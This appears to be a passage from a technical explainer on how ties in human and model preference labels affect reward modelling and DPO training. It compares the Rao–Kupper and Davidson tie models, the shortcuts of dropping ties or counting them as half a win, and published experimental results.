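|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

A tie has no effect when the model gives both responses the same reward. DPO starts this way because the language model and the reference model are identical at first, so every reward gap is zero. Ties only begin to affect training once other labels have moved the gaps, and they then push the gap back towards zero for responses that annotators couldn't tell apart. A Bradley–Terry label on the same pair would have a weight of 0.5 from the first step, in favour of whichever response the annotator happened to pick.

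### What forced choices do to the gaps

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu and colleagues calculate the damage from leaving out the tie option. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random when they would have declared a tie. A's share of the labels is then

s = Pr(A wins) + ½ Pr(tie),

and with unlimited labels the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of ln(s/(1 − s)). Substituting the Rao–Kupper probabilities and writing θ for e^α gives

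fitted gap = d + ln[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ].

For a positive gap d, the logarithm is negative, so the fitted gap is too small. The right-hand side still increases with d and is zero at d = 0, so the order of the responses doesn't change. The error never exceeds ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3. With this θ, the fitted gap is 1.61 when the true gap is 2. In policy training with β = 0.1, that difference reduces the odds of writing the better response by a factor of about 47.

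Forced ties shrink very small gaps by about a quarter and subtract at most 0.51 from large ones, whereas label flips compress the largest gaps most.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that undecided annotators guess at random. An annotator whose impression favours A by less than the threshold might still pick A when forced to choose. If everyone followed these slight impressions, A would win with probability σ(d) and the Bradley–Terry fit would be right. Annotators probably guess in some cases and follow their impressions in others, so 1.61 is a pessimistic estimate for a true gap of 2. It is too optimistic if undecided annotators fall back on a habit such as choosing the longer answer, since a habit can also reverse the order of close pairs.

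### Dropping ties or counting them as half a win

Instead of modelling ties, developers can discard them, or keep the Bradley–Terry loss and give each tie a soft label of 0.5. On average, the soft label has the same effect as labelling each tie by coin toss, but without the random variation. The table gives the gaps that the Bradley–Terry model fits under each treatment, depending on which model the annotators follow.

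| True gap | Rao–Kupper annotators, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper annotators, ties as 0.5 | Davidson annotators, ties dropped | Davidson annotators, ties as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 2.54 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

If Davidson's model is right, a developer can drop ties without bias, because the odds between A and B don't depend on them. Counting each tie as half a win for each response is also harmless, since it halves every reward gap and the developer can halve β to compensate. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, both shortcuts distort the gaps by an amount that varies with their size. Neither shortcut changes the order of the responses under either model.

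Choosing the wrong tie model can be worse than either shortcut. When the true gap is 2, a Davidson model with ν = 1 estimates a gap of 3.23 from annotators who follow the Rao–Kupper model, and a Rao–Kupper model with e^α = 3 estimates 1.26 from annotators who follow the Davidson model. Estimating α or ν from the data would reduce these errors, but the model would still be wrong about how quickly ties become rarer as the gap grows.

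Davidson's model and the soft label lead to similar training losses. At ν = 1, Davidson's model gives A a win with probability σ(d/2)² and a tie with probability 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2), as if the annotator had made two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons at half the gap and declared a tie when they disagreed. Apart from a constant, its loss is twice the Bradley–Terry loss at half the gap, with ties labelled 0.5. DPO with this tie model is therefore the same as DPO with ties labelled 0.5 and half the β, except that the loss is twice as large. A developer who can tune β gains nothing from Davidson's model unless ν differs from 1.

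Dropping ties also loses information, mainly evidence that the gap between two responses isn't very wide. A tie doesn't help show which of two nearly equal responses is better, because it is equally likely whichever is slightly ahead. For Rao–Kupper annotators with a known threshold of 1.10 and a true gap of 2, about 70 per cent of the information in a label comes from whether it is a tie, and the other 30 per cent from which response wins when there is no tie.

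Large developers have discarded much more than ties. For Llama 3, Meta kept only pairs with the two strongest grades of preference. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of the 2024 Qwen2 models generated several responses to each prompt and paired the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Both methods avoid forced guesses, but the resulting models do not learn which differences are too small to matter.

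### Ties labelled by language models

In the first of three tests of their analysis, Liu and colleagues made up a reward function, labelled pairs by the Rao–Kupper rule, and trained the same network with and without the tie model. The tie model's reward gaps were on average 0.02 to 0.04 closer to the true ones, and this advantage grew with the threshold, as the theory predicts. But the maximum possible shrinkage at these thresholds ranges from 0.22 to 1.62, so forced ties contributed little to the average error in this test.

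They also proposed a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, it treats the model's current gap as the shrunken one, solves the formula for the true gap, and uses this wider gap in the loss. As the paper describes it, the correction works in the wrong direction. Training adjusts the wider gap until it matches the labels, so the model's own gap is shrunk twice. With θ = 3 and a true gap of 2, the model would learn a gap of 1.28, compared with 1.61 without the correction. To undo the shrinkage, the loss would have to shrink the model's gap before comparing it with the labels.

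The correction still improved DPO in the tests. The accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF rose from 53.3 per cent without the correction to 60.4 per cent with θ = 5. All four accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of only 240 pairs and a standard error of about three points. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8 per cent of untied comparisons with ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7 per cent when Qwen2 was. The correction doesn't change the ideal order of responses, so any real gain in accuracy probably comes from giving more weight to labels that contradict the model's current ranking and less to those that already match it.

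The third test used pairs that language models had labelled as ties. The researchers asked Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were "equally good". Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5 per cent) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2 per cent). People on Chatbot Arena declare ties far more often. Part of the difference may come from the question, since a labeller could answer "no" about two equally bad responses. The training used θ = 5, which assumes that equal responses tie two thirds of the time.

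Because there were so few ties, the researchers trained on smaller datasets with varying shares of tied pairs. The tie model's win rate against DPO rose with that share and was well above 50 per cent when every pair was tied. They conclude that including ties improves the reward model. But training only on ties leaves the tie model unchanged, because every gap is already zero. The all-ties comparison is therefore between an untrained starting model and one that DPO has trained on arbitrary winners. It is good evidence that forced labels on close pairs do harm, but not that the model learns anything useful from tied pairs.

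Liu and colleagues name the absence of ties labelled by people as the main limitation of their work.

### Translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues built their ties from automatic scores. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a DPO model on all the pairs and then, for each post, treated the pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie.

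The experiments compared four kinds of training. Two used ordinary DPO, one on the clear pairs alone and the other on all the pairs. In the second, the winner of each tie was either the response with the slightly better score or the one recorded as preferred in the dataset. The other two used the tie models on all the pairs and treated the ties as ties. The table gives results for a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries, which an automatic judge compared with 256 written by people. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model.

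| Training | Best win rate | Divergence at that point | Win rate at the divergence nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 71.5% | 57 | 63.7% |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 69.5% | 71 | 57.8% |
| Rao–Kupper | 68.0% | 12 | 68.0% |
| Davidson | 71.5% | 54 | 67.2% |

Modelling the ties gave better summaries at the same divergence from the reference model, but it didn't raise the best win rate. The four-point lead at a divergence of 10 could be chance, because each win rate comes from a single training run and has a standard error of about three points. However, the tie models were also ahead at several other divergences between about 4 and 20, which makes a real advantage more likely.

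The translation results are weaker. On Chinese to English, the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, came from a DPO model trained without ties that had learned to write repetitive translations three times as long as the human ones. Apart from that run, DPO without ties and both tie models peaked at 67.1, up from 61.6 before training. The tie models reached 67.1 at divergences as low as 12 or 13, compared with 29 for DPO. But DPO still scored 67.1 at the largest β tested, so a larger β might have reduced its divergence without lowering its score. On French to English, every method's best score was between 76.4 and 76.6. The Rao–Kupper model's best French run produced translations 20 per cent longer than the human ones. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 31.4, compared with about 39 for DPO.

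The tie models beat DPO with forced winners because naming a winner for tied pairs hurt training, so their advantage doesn't show that developers need a tie model rather than a soft label. In these experiments ν was 1, so the Davidson results are also the results of DPO with half the β and ties counted as half a win for each response. On summaries, this method did about as well as the Rao–Kupper model.

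Chen and colleagues also checked that the tied summaries were close. When they swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair, DPO's win rate was 60.9 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent with the original order. The recorded winners in those pairs therefore contained little useful information.

### Gaps on unseen ties

The clearest benefit of training on ties is in the reward gaps. Chen and colleagues built new clear and tied pairs from other Chinese sentences and calculated each translation model's implied reward gap between the better-scoring version and the other. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this gap for models trained with β = 0.1.

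| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

Models trained only on clear pairs were just as confident about ties. Their reward gaps on tied pairs were about 13 in either direction, which implies near certainty that people would prefer one of two translations of almost equal quality. So although dropping close pairs protects a model from bad labels, it doesn't teach the model to be indifferent between close responses. The tie models' gaps were only about a third as spread out on tied pairs as on clear pairs, so these models didn't improve just by shrinking all the rewards.

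The models also became better at recognising ties. With the thresholds above, the Rao–Kupper model classifies a pair as tied if its gap is below about 0.85. By this rule, DPO trained on clear pairs correctly identified 87 per cent of clear pairs but only 33 per cent of ties. Rao–Kupper training lowered accuracy on clear pairs to 75 per cent but raised it on ties to 72 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 60 to 73 per cent. BLEURT defined the ties in both the training and the test data, so the models may have learned BLEURT's criterion for a close pair, which could differ from a reader's.

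RewardBench 2 (2025) tests reward models for a similar ability. Some of its questions have several equally correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. An ordinary accuracy test would miss a strong preference for "red" over "blue", because it never compares two correct answers.

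### Ties declared by people

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, put the Rao–Kupper model into DPO and tested it on ties labelled by machines and by humans. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had scored each response, and the researchers treated pairs with the same score as tied. In the Chatbot Arena data, visitors had declared the ties themselves. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy in per cent. The UltraFeedback test consisted of 1,500 pairs with a clear winner.

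| Training method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| TODO, α = 0.2 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| TODO, α = 0.8 | diverged | 75.5 | 77.3 | 76.4 |

Ties lowered DPO's accuracy on both datasets. With TODO, human ties raised accuracy by up to 1.7 points at the three lower thresholds, while machine ties lowered it slightly. Human ties may reflect real equivalence more often, since two responses can get the same GPT-4 score and still differ in ways that matter. These results are encouraging for human ties but don't establish a benefit, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points on a test of this size and the gain on Arena shrinks to 0.3 points at α = 0.5.

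The thresholds in these tests are also too low to describe human ties well. At α = 0.5, the model gives equally good responses a 24 per cent chance of tying, and at α = 0.1 only 5 per cent. A tie can be the most probable outcome only if e^α is above 2, or α above about 0.69, so these models would not predict a tie for any pair. Guo and colleagues needed low thresholds because training became unstable with higher ones, and at α = 1.2 it diverged on three of the four datasets. Chen and colleagues used 1.10 without reporting this problem, probably because their β was much larger. The threshold applies to the reward gap, which is β times the change in the log-odds. With β = 0.01, the value in the main TODO tests, the log-odds have to change by 50 to produce a gap of 0.5.

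Much of TODO's advantage over DPO appears even without ties in the training data. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral averaged 71.0 per cent after TODO training without ties, compared with 66.2 per cent after DPO. The best mixture with ties raised TODO's average to only 71.2. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a constant margin, so the margin must account for almost all of the difference. The DPO score may also be unusually low, since it was three points below the model's score before preference training, and DPO with 10 per cent ties scored 70.6.

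Conversation quality followed a similar pattern. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 scores out of ten, Mistral's score fell from 6.74 to 6.24 as the share of ties in TODO training rose from zero to 30 per cent. Llama 3 scored 6.91 with 20 per cent ties, its best result, compared with 6.74 without any.

The UltraFeedback experiments made it harder for ties to help, because Guo and colleagues kept each training set at 20,000 pairs. When 20 per cent of a set was ties, the ties took the place of 4,000 pairs that had a clear winner. A developer who has already collected some ties can keep them without discarding other pairs. Chen and colleagues' experiments are closer to that situation, since they added ties to an unchanged set of pairs with clear winners.

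### Letting labellers decline

Giving labellers a tie option could also improve the remaining labels. *When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) reports that small language models that could declare ties produced better training data than large models or human experts required to pick a winner. It argues that respecting the limits of a labeller's judgement matters more than using a more capable labeller.

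The direction of the result is plausible. Suppose half of all pairs are close. A small model labels 90 per cent of clear pairs correctly and guesses on close ones, while a larger model labels 95 per cent of clear pairs and 60 per cent of close ones correctly. If the larger model has to choose a winner every time, it is right on 77.5 per cent of pairs. If the small model declares a tie on every close pair, 90 per cent of the winners it names are right, but the larger model would reach 95 per cent by doing the same. The result is therefore a reason to offer ties to every labeller, and it doesn't show that capability matters less when both models can declare them. The small model also has to identify which pairs are too close for it to judge, and language models with a consistent bias may confidently pick a winner when they should declare a tie.

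### Ties that correct a misleading cue

Ties can also teach a model which features to ignore. Suppose the better response in every clear pair is one unit higher in both quality and confidence of tone. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two, the labels determine only the sum of the weights. A model with weights of 2 on quality and 0 on confidence then fits as well as one with 0 on quality and 2 on confidence, which rewards only tone. If we add tied pairs with equal quality but different confidence, their reward gap depends only on the confidence weight, and the tie loss is lowest when that weight is zero.

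*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about another ICML paper, applies this idea to misleading cues in general. A model can rely on a cue that usually accompanies good behaviour in training, then fail when the two no longer occur together. According to the post, training on ties provably reduces the weight the model gives such cues, given an assumption about the stability of training. In the experiment it describes, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters chooses between two hotels for a user, which is a much simpler task than comparing chatbot answers.

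The method can reduce a model's reliance on a misleading cue only if the cue doesn't fool annotators. According to the post's reply to a comment, ties based on careful judgement reduce the weight of what looks good at a glance, but can't take the model beyond what looks good after careful study. If a false claim fools every annotator, they will call a false answer and a true one equally good, and the tie will teach the model to ignore the difference. The tied responses must also differ in the misleading feature. Two nearly identical responses are easy to label as a tie but teach the model almost nothing about what to ignore.

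### When annotators use ties too often

A tie button gives annotators an easy way to avoid a difficult comparison. Suppose they follow the Rao–Kupper model with e^α = 3, except that for one label in five they declare a tie without reading the responses properly. A model with the correct threshold then fits a true gap of 1 as 0.75 and a true gap of 3 as 1.97. Wide gaps shrink most because a tie on an apparently clear pair has a large weight in the fit.

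Dropping ties avoids this problem. If annotators skip comparisons equally often on all kinds of pairs, the skipped ones don't affect the odds among the winners they name. The developer loses the information in honest ties but doesn't have to trust the dishonest ones. Alternatively, the model can include a fixed chance of a careless tie, as other losses do for label flips. Ties on pairs with very different responses would help estimate this chance, since the Rao–Kupper model predicts only 2 per cent ties at a gap of 5.

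Annotators can also honestly vary in how readily they see a difference, as the painting experts did. A model could allow for this with a separate threshold for each annotator, if the dataset records who gave each label and contains enough labels from everyone. With one shared threshold, a cautious annotator's ties would lead the model to estimate that the responses are closer than they are.

### Both good and both bad

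The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models treat a tie between two excellent answers the same as a tie between two useless ones, because both models depend only on the reward gap. In DPO, the tie loss is the same whether training doubles the probability of both responses or halves it. A developer would want to raise the probability of two excellent answers and lower that of two useless ones, but an ordinary tie label doesn't distinguish these cases.

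*When Labelers Stay Silent* sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad" to give the model extra guidance. The distinction is an absolute judgement of quality, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't provide. Making it would take annotators little extra effort, since they have already read both responses when they decide that neither is better. But as with rating scales, the labels could be inconsistent because some annotators are stricter than others.

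Neither category covers an annotator who is torn between, say, an accurate answer and a kind one. If developers use such ties to teach the model that accuracy and kindness don't matter, they will remove the qualities that made the choice difficult.
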